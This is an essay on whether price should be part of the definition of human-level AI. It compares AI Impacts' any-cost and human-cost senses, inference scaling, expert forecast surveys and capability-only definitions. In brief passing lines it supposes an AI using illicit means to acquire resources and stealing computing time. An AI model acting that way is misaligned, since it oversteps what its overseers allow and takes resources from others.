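# Whether cost belongs in the definition of human-level AI

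## Two meanings of human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a human can do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their exact tests for it differ. Some definitions require the machine to cost no more than a person, or to use no more resources. Others require only the ability, however much the machine costs to run. The choice of definition affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive and claims that it already has.

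AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, asked on its reference page for the term whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, or whether it must also come at a human price. It noted that in common usage the term can mean either AI that can reproduce a human at any cost and any speed ("human-level at any cost"), or AI that can replace a human because it is as cheap as one and works in the same situations ("human-level at human cost"). Replacement is the harder test because speed matters as well as price. A machine that took a month to do an afternoon's work could hardly replace a human, even if it reproduced everything the human did.

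A year later, Katja Grace, a researcher at the group, argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that the any-cost machine could plausibly come years before the human-priced one and should arguably be much less exciting economically. Yet people often imagine the two arriving together, seemingly because they lack separate concepts for them. Someone who hears "human-level AI by 2040" may picture mass unemployment in 2040, when the forecaster meant a single very expensive machine in a laboratory.

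A low price cannot make up for missing ability. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If this AI does not count as human-level, machines could put all humans out of work without being human-level. If it does count because customers prefer the lower price, then so do plenty of existing machines, and AI Impacts says this is not what people mean by the term. So working at human cost is best understood as a condition in addition to ability (a cost condition).

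### Which questions depend on the price

AI Impacts considers human-level AI at any cost relevant to how people will respond to such AI, and to whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. It considers human-level AI at human cost relevant to replacing workers, very fast economic growth, and whether legitimate AI development could grow into an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace.

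Cost matters more for some consequences of human-level AI than for others, depending on who pays. An employer compares the cost of the AI with a worker's wage, and a laboratory that wants to automate its own research makes much the same comparison. But an AI that steals computing time doesn't pay for it, and a single demonstration may be enough to alarm a government, however much it cost.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that an interval between the two could be useful. If the first human-level systems cost more than equivalent human labour, policymakers could watch demonstrations and safety researchers could study the systems before they transformed society. High running costs would give less protection against misuse. Someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons, could spend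 heavily on those without paying to run the system at scale.

Still, this sorting isn't exact. *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026) divides the significance of AI into a flood of cheap cognitive labour and the arrival of new agents whose values nobody knows. The first requires a low price. The second seems to depend mostly on ability, but cost matters there too. Part of Grace's worry is how many agents people could create, which depends on what each costs to run, so a million cheap agents would pose a different problem from one that costs ten billion dollars.

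Employers could also begin replacing workers before the price of AI falls to the human level. AI Impacts expects the first machine that equals humans at every skill to be far better than humans at many of them, and an employer might well pay more than a wage for such a machine. AI Impacts points out that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and that by that standard a microscope would count as "super-human". A definition that requires strict price parity may therefore date the economic effects too late.

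### What it costs to train a model and to run it

Any AI system has a training cost, which the developer pays to produce the model, and a running cost, which somebody pays each time the model does a task. The cost per task is the total running cost divided by the number of tasks attempted. When people ask whether an AI is as cheap as a human, they usually mean the running cost.

For years there was a decent reason to expect AI to reach human level in both senses at the same time. Developers improved their models mainly by training them with more computation, and training a leading model takes a vast number of chips. Once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies of the model. Ord cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ord argues that human-level AI developed this way might well cost much less than human labour from the first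 day. The assumption that Grace noticed was partly a matter of vocabulary, but it also fitted how developers were building AI.

Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's answers by spending more when it runs. A language model produces text piece by piece, and every piece takes computation. Developers can let the model write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. They can therefore spend more on harder problems, in Ord's example 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simpler one. They can't do this with extra training, because scaling up training tenfold makes every later use more expensive. Spending more when the model runs works best where someone can check the answer objectively, as in some mathematics and programming.

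How much does the extra spending buy? Ord reports that ten times the running computation can improve performance as much as three to ten times the training computation, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. An earlier version of his analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb:

effective scale-up = training scale-up + 0.7 × running scale-up

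The formula counts each quantity in factors of ten, so a hundredfold increase in running computation counts as two. That increase is worth 1.4 factors of ten in training, or about 25 times as much training computation. But a given stock of chips can then handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

So a model now has a range of abilities and running costs, and the two meanings of human-level AI refer to different points on that range. The any-cost meaning counts the best the model can do at any setting, while the human-cost meaning counts only what it can do below the human's price. Ord suggests comparing job by job, asking whether the first systems that do a particular job better than humans cost more or less than the wages for that job. The price gap is the AI's cost for a task divided by the human's cost for the same task.

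The price that an AI company charges customers may also change at a different rate from its own computing costs. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, from better hardware (about 1.5 times) and more efficient software (about three times). The prices that customers pay to reach a fixed benchmark score have fallen faster since 2023, by five to ten times a year on one estimate and 13 times on another. Part of the difference comes from competition between sellers. A company that sold access at a loss could make its model seem as cheap as a human doing the same work while the model still cost more to run.

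### How far apart the two dates could lie

Genewein and colleagues also split progress in AI capability into effectiveness and efficiency. Effectiveness is a system's ability to perform, on its own, tasks that AI could not solve before. Efficiency is the ability to get equivalent results with fewer computational and economic resources. In these terms, gains in effectiveness lead to the any-cost machine, and gains in efficiency then lower its cost to the human level. The two interact because a developer can use an efficiency gain to run more reasoning per question and so solve harder problems for the same money.

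AI Impacts concluded that it was hard to infer anything useful about how long the second step would take, even if hardware kept getting cheaper. Few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short wait, but some did, and an early human-level AI might also be much slower than a person.

How long the ten-billion-dollar machine would remain more expensive than a human worker depends heavily on how fast costs fall. In another estimate, AI Impacts puts human earnings at very roughly $100 an hour, or $200,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. The machine would then cost 50,000 times as much as the worker. If costs fell tenfold every four years, the rate at which Grace thought hardware was getting cheaper in 2015, closing that gap would take almost 19 years. It would take just under eight years at the fourfold annual decline that Genewein and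 colleagues estimate, and less than five at the tenfold annual decline in one of the price estimates. These illustrative calculations assume that the machine's workload stays the same. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI might need much more computation, and that in contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI gives both sides a reason to use more of it.

An older dispute shows how the choice of price threshold changes a forecast. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected the largest supercomputers to be powerful enough to mimic a human mind within about a decade, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would waste machines worth tens of millions of dollars on work that any human can do. In his view, human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and he suggested about $1,000 for the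 "brain". Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, quotes the passage but disagrees with the figure. She expected someone to build such an AI by the time it cost about $1 million, since a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about that much. A $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, far less than the people it replaced.

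That thousandfold disagreement over an acceptable price moved the date by a bit over a decade, but it was a minor source of doubt compared with the uncertainty about ability. Grace found that hardware to match the brain's computation cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour in 2015, depending on whose estimate of that computation she used. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* bases its estimate on the brain's capacity to move information around and arrives at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. All of these prices are for hardware alone, which is no use without the software to run on it.

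A low enough price does not guarantee that anyone will use the machine. Feasibility means that the AI could do the work, and adoption means that people use it for that work. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a small group of diners prefers human waiters, a few will keep their jobs whatever the machines can do. Price is hard to assign to either feasibility or adoption. One could say that an AI worker costing ten billion dollars is feasible but not adopted, because nobody will pay for it. Yet in the expert surveys that AI Impacts describes, machines must be cheaper than workers, even though respondents are told to think of "feasibility, not adoption". This is coherent if the running cost counts as a property of the machine and diners' tastes do not.

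### Five ways cost can enter a definition

Human-level at any cost and human-level at human cost do not exhaust the possibilities. Cost can enter a definition in five ways:

1. Not at all. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, at no stated price.
2. As a price relative to a human. The AI must do the work for no more than a person would cost.
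3. As a fixed budget. The author names a sum, such as Moravec's $1,000, and the AI must manage within it.
4. As efficiency of learning or action. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test of AI systems in unfamiliar environments, compares the number of moves that a system needs with the number that humans need.
5. As a market result. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* mentions a threshold of $100 billion in profit.

Some definitions don't fit neatly into either meaning. *AGI*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes a 1997 definition that requires AI to rival or surpass the human brain in "complexity and speed". This limits how long the machine may take but not how much it may cost.

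Efficiency measures are attractive because they don't require converting between machine costs and human wages. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that any definition based on learning or adapting has a clear measure, which is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. It objects that some definitions based on performance alone describe systems that could not exist with finite resources. But a system that learns from few examples, or makes few moves, may still be expensive to run. It may do an enormous amount of computation before each move, which a count of moves doesn't include.

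Setting the price relative to a human raises a different problem, because humans don't have a standard price. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" comes with no agreed set of tasks and no fixed resource budget against which to measure performance. This is also a problem for capability-only definitions, since someone still has to choose which human to compare the AI with. It is worse for a cost condition because wages for the same work differ so much between countries. An AI that costs $20 an hour may be cheaper than a bookkeeper in Zurich but more expensive than one in Manila. A fixed budget avoids this problem, but someone has to pick the amount, and that amount gets easier to meet every year as computation becomes cheaper.

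## Expert surveys that ask for "better and more cheaply"

One long-running series of forecasts includes cost relative to human workers in its definition. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, asking researchers who publish at leading AI venues when they expect "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds and defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". It also asks them to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption.

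### What the definition requires

The word "unaided" rules out machines that need human help, but the definition doesn't specify whether supervision counts as help. Suppose a machine drafts contracts and a lawyer spends ten minutes checking each one. If checking counts as help, the machine isn't unaided, however cheap it is. Otherwise, the machine's cost should presumably include the lawyer's time.

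Because the definition covers "every task", the cost condition delays HLMI only if some task is still more expensive for machines than for people once machines can do every task better. Suppose machines write better novels than people in 2030 but can't do so more cheaply until 2040. Suppose also that surgery is the last task they master, in 2045, and that they cost less than surgeons from the start. HLMI then arrives in 2045 whether or not the definition mentions cost.

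More generally, let *a* be the year when machines can first do a given task better than people at any price, and *c* the year when they can do it both better and more cheaply. Then:

delay from the cost condition = latest *c* of any task − latest *a* of any task

The cost condition might not delay HLMI at all, and the delay can't be longer than the longest wait for machines to go from doing a single task better than people to also doing it more cheaply. So AI could remain more expensive than people at many tasks for years without changing the HLMI date. The cost condition matters most if the tasks that machines master last are also expensive for them, perhaps because those tasks require specialised robots or enormous amounts of computation.

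Matching human performance is not enough to count as "better". A machine that was as good as a surgeon, at the same price, would be human-level at human cost but would meet neither the quality nor the cost condition for HLMI. The definition also doesn't specify whether the machine has to beat an average worker or the best one.

Of the terms in the definition, "more cheaply" leaves the most to the respondent's interpretation. The definition doesn't specify which country's or which year's wages to use. The year matters because wages might well fall once machines compete for the work, and the machines would then have to be cheaper still. The machine's running cost clearly counts, but one respondent might also include the purchase of a robot, a share of the training cost and the pay of the technicians who maintain the system, while another might include only electricity and computer time.

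The instruction to think of feasibility also makes the question harder to answer. In a companion question about the automation of jobs, it is enough that suitable machines "could be built", so respondents may have to guess the price of a machine that nobody has made or sold. For 39 narrower milestones in the same survey, such as folding laundry, "feasible" instead means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Because this definition involves no comparison with a wage, a laundry-folding robot that cost $10 million a year to run could meet the laundry milestone while its cost kept HLMI from being reached.

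### How the forecasts have moved

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six AI conferences and journals. It put different questions to random subsets of them to keep the survey short, and 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

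A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060, and it had hardly moved in the previous six years. The 13-year drop came after the launch of ChatGPT and a year of broad progress in AI.

AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the 50% date had moved to 2042. This is the most recent result in the series, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before almost two years of rapid progress.

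| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 round.)

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, so a change in the price condition can't explain why the date came forward. But the survey doesn't show what respondents changed their minds about, because the question asks for a single date that covers both capability and price. Someone who moved from 2060 to 2047 may have expected capable machines sooner, or may have expected the same machines to become cheap sooner.

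The people who answered may not be representative of AI researchers. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. In 2023, however, Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. They also point out that expertise in AI research isn't expertise in forecasting.

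### The same price condition, 69 years later

The right-hand column of the table comes from the companion question, which asked about "full automation of labor". AI Impacts defines this as the point when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that some participants received this question and others received the HLMI question. In 2023, 774 people answered the question about full automation. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

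This is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz headed his discussion of the results in *AI Impacts Survey* "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, though they mention some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before forecasting full automation, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than people who have read the words "every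 task". In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years, and Portfolio reports that the researchers still had no clear explanation.

Price can't explain the gap in any simple way, because both definitions contain the same price condition. It could still play some part if people think harder about the price of a robot surgeon than about the price of machines in general. The gap is mainly a reason to be careful when comparing other surveys. If swapping "tasks" for "occupations" goes with a difference of 69 years, we can learn little about the effect of any one clause from a difference of ten or twenty years between two surveys. The gap also suggests that many respondents don't work through the definition word by word, and some may hardly have considered cost.

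Even the answer format affects the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For the same definition of HLMI, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

### Surveys that mention no price

If respondents take the cost condition seriously, surveys that leave it out should produce earlier dates. Three older surveys offer a rough test.

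In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used similar wording in a survey of 2,000 members of the US public, which asked about machines that could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human (*High-level machine intelligence*).

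| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Machines must do | Price condition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | No | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better than human workers | Yes | 2061 |
| GovAI | 2018 | US public | Almost all tasks, better than the median human | No | 2026 |
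| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | Almost all tasks, better than the median paid worker | No | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | AI researchers | Every task, better than human workers | Yes | 2060 |

Müller and Bostrom's date is 21 years earlier than the one AI Impacts obtained in 2016, which fits the prediction, but their milestone is also easier for reasons other than cost. "Most professions" leaves out the hardest ones, and matching a typical human is easier than beating every worker. They also used only the fixed-probabilities format. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents given that format put HLMI seven years earlier than the combined forecast.

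The reported date also depends on how the answers are combined. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Their respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pull an average far into the future. Among participants from a conference on AGI, the median for the 50% date was 2040 but the mean was 2073. AI Impacts averages whole curves instead, which can give a later date than a median would. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 survey put a 50% chance of full automation 100 years away, which would be 2116. The averaged curves gave 2136.

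Zhang and colleagues provide the most informative comparison. In 2019 they surveyed people similar to the AI Impacts respondents, between two AI Impacts rounds that produced almost identical forecast dates. Their milestone should have been easier in three respects: it had no price condition, it allowed for some tasks that machines couldn't do, and it compared machines with the median worker. Yet the newly contacted researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2060, the same year that AI Impacts found in 2022. If the cost condition had a large effect on people's answers, some of that effect should have appeared here. The 2019 group may have been more pessimistic, which could have hidden the effect of the easier milestone. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing the price condition brings expert forecasts forward by decades.

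Who answers the survey seems to matter much more. Using the same method as AI Impacts, GovAI calculated that the American public gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. The researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, who answered a very similar question a year later, gave a date 34 years later. The median member of the public put the chance at 54% by 2028 and 70% by 2038. GovAI also cites a survey by Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, in which the median expert gave 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039.

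GovAI didn't think its definition explained why its results differed from the experts'. It argued that the gap was too large, and said that it had found similar results in a 2017 pilot survey with the definition that AI Impacts used. The second argument doesn't work, because GovAI gives a different wording for the pilot. That wording refers to computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being" and mentions neither every task nor price. When GovAI described the AI Impacts definition as stricter than its own, it mentioned that machines had to be better than all humans at all tasks, but not that they had to be cheaper.

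Surveys can give different dates for reasons other than cost. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on a Romanian technology site, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. That makes 66% within five years, whereas the latest AI Impacts survey put the 50% date at 2042. A cost condition would produce a difference in this direction, but the surveys differ in other ways too. The Cybernews definition covers only intellectual tasks, so a machine needn't be able to fold laundry or repair a roof, and it requires only a wide range of those tasks, not all of them. The Cybernews respondents also had almost two more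 years of progress to go on, and the sample was small.

Besides asking for dates, the AI Impacts survey asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress gave a median of 19 years to human level in a given area, against 24 years for HLMI. Grace and colleagues mention no price in connection with the question about progress. Cost could plausibly explain the five-year difference, but reaching human level in one area is also much easier than reaching it in every area.

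So the dates don't consistently differ in the direction we would expect from a cost condition, and where they do, something else could explain it. The surveys also differ in the share of tasks, the human the machine has to beat, the year they were run, the people surveyed, the answer format and the way of combining the answers. We therefore can't use them to work out how many years the words "and more cheaply" add.

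A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers also does every task better, so anyone who answers consistently must expect machines that do every task better regardless of cost to arrive no later than HLMI. If the researchers in the 2024 round read the question carefully, their 50% date for such machines would be 2042 or earlier. People who quote 2042 as the date when researchers expect human-level AI, without mentioning the cost condition, may be giving a date that is too late for what they have in mind.

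### A question that would isolate the price

No survey seems to have asked the same people for dates both with and without the price condition, or randomly assigned people to one version of the question. AI Impacts already assigns other variations at random, so it could add this one without changing much else.

One group of respondents would get the current definition. A second would get the same sentence without "and more cheaply", and a third would read that machines can accomplish every task better than human workers, however much the machines cost to run. The third version is necessary because some people may assume a reasonable price even when the question doesn't mention one. If the first two groups gave the same date and the third gave a much earlier one, this would suggest that people assume by default that "human-level" includes a reasonable price. If all three gave the same date,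 either respondents expect machines to do the last tasks cheaply as soon as they can do them at all, or they aren't paying attention to the price.

The survey could tell those two explanations apart by also asking how much machines will cost, compared with human workers, when they can first do every task better. It would need to state what the cost includes (say, computation, equipment and human supervision) and which wage to use. Asking each person for both dates would also show how many give an any-cost date later than their HLMI date, which would mean they had misunderstood the question. But seeing the two versions side by side might prompt people to invent a gap they'd never thought about, so it would be better to ask for the second date only after everyone had answered the first.

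## Definitions that count capability at any cost

Other definitions depend only on what an AI can do. A detailed example is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the research organisation Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025. They compare AI with a well-educated adult, using tests like those psychologists give people.

The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed by using statistics to find which mental skills tend to go together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten of them, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

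| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

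GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models, so the 57% score doesn't show how the best current systems would do.

The score depends on speed but not on price. Ten short tests cover skills such as reading, arithmetic, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, and the AI earns 1% for each test on which it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Time a model spends "thinking" about a simple task counts against it. GPT-5 earned 3% on these tests, for reading, writing and arithmetic.

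This restriction is fairly weak because the speed tests use very simple tasks, such as dividing 72 by 2 or drawing circles with a mouse for 30 seconds. An AI that did these instantly but took a month to write a report could still get all ten points for speed. The speed requirement could also make a qualifying AI more expensive, since a developer can often make a model faster by running it on more or better chips.

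Current models can't store new memories, so developers give them a long record of earlier work to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround inefficient and computationally expensive, but a model that relies on it loses marks for its poor memory, not for its cost. If the workaround ever worked perfectly at enormous expense, the memory tests probably wouldn't lower the model's score. One test, for example, is whether the AI can recall the plot of a film it saw last weekend. An AI could presumably do that if, before each answer, it reread everything it had ever seen.

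Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Unlike their AGI, it must also do physical tasks. Replacement AI is very close to HLMI, except that HLMI covers every task. The latest AI Impacts survey date for HLMI, 2042, is therefore much closer to a forecast of Replacement AI than of AGI as they define it. They also reject profit as a test of AGI, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

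### Potential rather than deployment

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a grid that also leaves out cost. The grid classifies systems by generality and performance. A system is either narrow, such as a chess program, or general, meaning it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new ones. On performance, an "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

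A system has to perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to reach that level of general AI. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches many existing definitions. In September 2023 they put ChatGPT one level lower, at "Emerging AGI", because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

One of Morris and colleagues' six principles for defining AGI is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, a system is AGI if a demonstration shows that it can do the required tasks well enough, even if nobody ever uses it. Requiring deployment would make a system's status as AGI depend on laws, social attitudes and safety concerns, which aren't technical limits of the system. They don't list price among these obstacles, but nothing in their grid excludes an extremely expensive demonstration.

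But they also want tests to reflect how systems perform in real use. For example, they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in theory but suggest that it may be only "Competent" in practice, because most people struggle to write good instructions for it. A small budget could lower performance in the same way. Suppose a model reaches the 90th percentile with $1,000 of computation per question, but only the 50th with the ten cents' worth that most customers would pay for. Most customers would then get Competent performance from a system that was Expert in the laboratory.

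Leaving out cost matters more when Morris and colleagues use the levels to predict risks. They associate Expert AGI with job losses, as machines become able to replace people in more industries. But an Expert AGI that cost a thousand times a worker's wage would put hardly anyone out of work.

### Reasons to leave cost out

A machine's price can change while the machine stays the same. Suppose an AI does a bookkeeper's job for $25 an hour and the bookkeeper earns $20. The AI isn't human-level under a definition that requires it to cost no more than a person. If the supplier cuts the price to $18 to win customers, the AI becomes human-level. If a chip shortage later pushes the price up to $30, it stops being human-level, though its code hasn't changed.

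Aguilera Briones (2026) makes a related objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, arguing that a machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching the worker's mind at all. He concludes that economic definitions combine a claim about capability with the economics of deployment, so they may suit a forecast about jobs but don't directly measure cognition.

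Someone who cares mainly about jobs could reply that, in the bookkeeping example, the answer ought to change because the employer's decision changes too. A definition could also avoid some of the instability by using the supplier's computing costs instead of its prices, and by measuring wages in a fixed year. This would remove the effect of discounts, but the same AI could still become human-level because a better chip made it cheaper to run.

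Leaving cost out also makes sense when the concern is misuse, because, as Ord argued, high running costs give less protection against it. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither definition includes a price. But AI of either kind could arrive before AGI, so there is also reason to track each danger separately instead of waiting for AGI, however it is defined.

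A third reason is that when a single test covers both ability and cost, a failure may not show which was the problem. Imagine one AI that can do every job at ten times the human wage, and another that can do only half of all jobs, at a hundredth of the wage. Both fail the test because neither can replace every worker at a human wage. But the first only has to become cheaper, while the second may need a scientific breakthrough. Someone planning for the next five years would want to know which kind of AI they had.

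Definitions that leave out cost can have this problem too. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, so they recommend reporting all ten component scores. Supporters of a cost condition could likewise report an AI's ability and price separately before saying whether it passes.

Even when a definition ignores cost, testers have to decide how much computation to allow, because a model can often do better by reasoning for longer. The GPT-5 scores come from its "Auto" mode, in which the software chooses how long to reason. They therefore measure what GPT-5 could do at one level of spending, which the score table doesn't give, rather than the best it could do at any cost. Under a definition that ignores cost, 57% might be too low.

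### Different verdicts without a price

Aguilera Briones's DAF-AGI framework suggests that people would disagree about whether AGI had arrived even if they all ignored cost. He sorted definitions of AGI into five families according to what they count as an achievement, then applied them to the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. He had put this claim together from arguments made between 2023 and 2025.

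| Family | What counts | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating humans at a set of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are favourable |
| Economic | Replacing paid human work | Unclear without evidence of replacement |
| Levels | A place on a scale, as in Morris and colleagues' grid | No, only "Emerging AGI" |
| Psychological testing | Matching a person's full range of abilities, as in *A Definition of AGI* | No |
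| Learning efficiency | Acquiring new skills efficiently | No |

He also includes a sixth position, which rejects the idea of a single definition and so gives no verdict.

Only some definitions in the economic family include a price. Aguilera Briones describes the family as covering machines that do most valuable work "more cheaply", but the definition he chose to represent it, from OpenAI's charter, doesn't mention cost. The "yes" and the three "no" verdicts all come from definitions without a price. The performance and psychological definitions can use the same human for comparison, a well-educated adult. Their verdicts differ because the performance definition lets the claimant choose the tasks, while the psychological definition requires the whole range of abilities.

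We shouldn't put much weight on the framework. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and he says the framework still needs independent testing. His evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts don't apply to newer systems. But the central disagreement doesn't depend on his scoring. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and 57% overall, so whether it counts as human-level depends on how many abilities a definition includes.

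### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, and say the evidence is clear. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent.

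Their evidence is mostly what AI has already done. In a Turing test, in which people chat by text and guess whether they are talking to a human or a machine, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. Language models have also performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

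The argument gives no prices for these achievements, but it doesn't need them if the claim is about intelligence. A lawyer doesn't become less intelligent when she doubles her fees, and the mathematics results would still show that a machine can do olympiad mathematics if each had cost a million dollars. Whether the argument establishes human-level AI at any cost depends on whether the achievements are broad enough.

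*Turing cycles* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This change makes cost relevant because many people use AGI to mean a technology that can take over human work, and for them the price may be part of the meaning. Chen and colleagues' evidence wouldn't establish AGI in that sense without a further argument about what the systems cost. The summary *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent* describes how the definition of AGI has picked up extra expectations over time, such as perfection. Matching the price of human work could be another, although people who want to know about jobs have a better reason to ask about price than to demand perfection.

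### A machine that stores every reply

The strongest objection to ignoring resources altogether comes from a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagined a machine that could answer questions as an intelligent person would, just by looking up replies that its programmers had stored in advance. He used this example to support the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

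The machine would pass any conversation test of a fixed length, but it wouldn't work anything out, so Block concluded that it had no intelligence. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that it had none, but he argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the problem lies in the machine's use of language, not in its internal processes.

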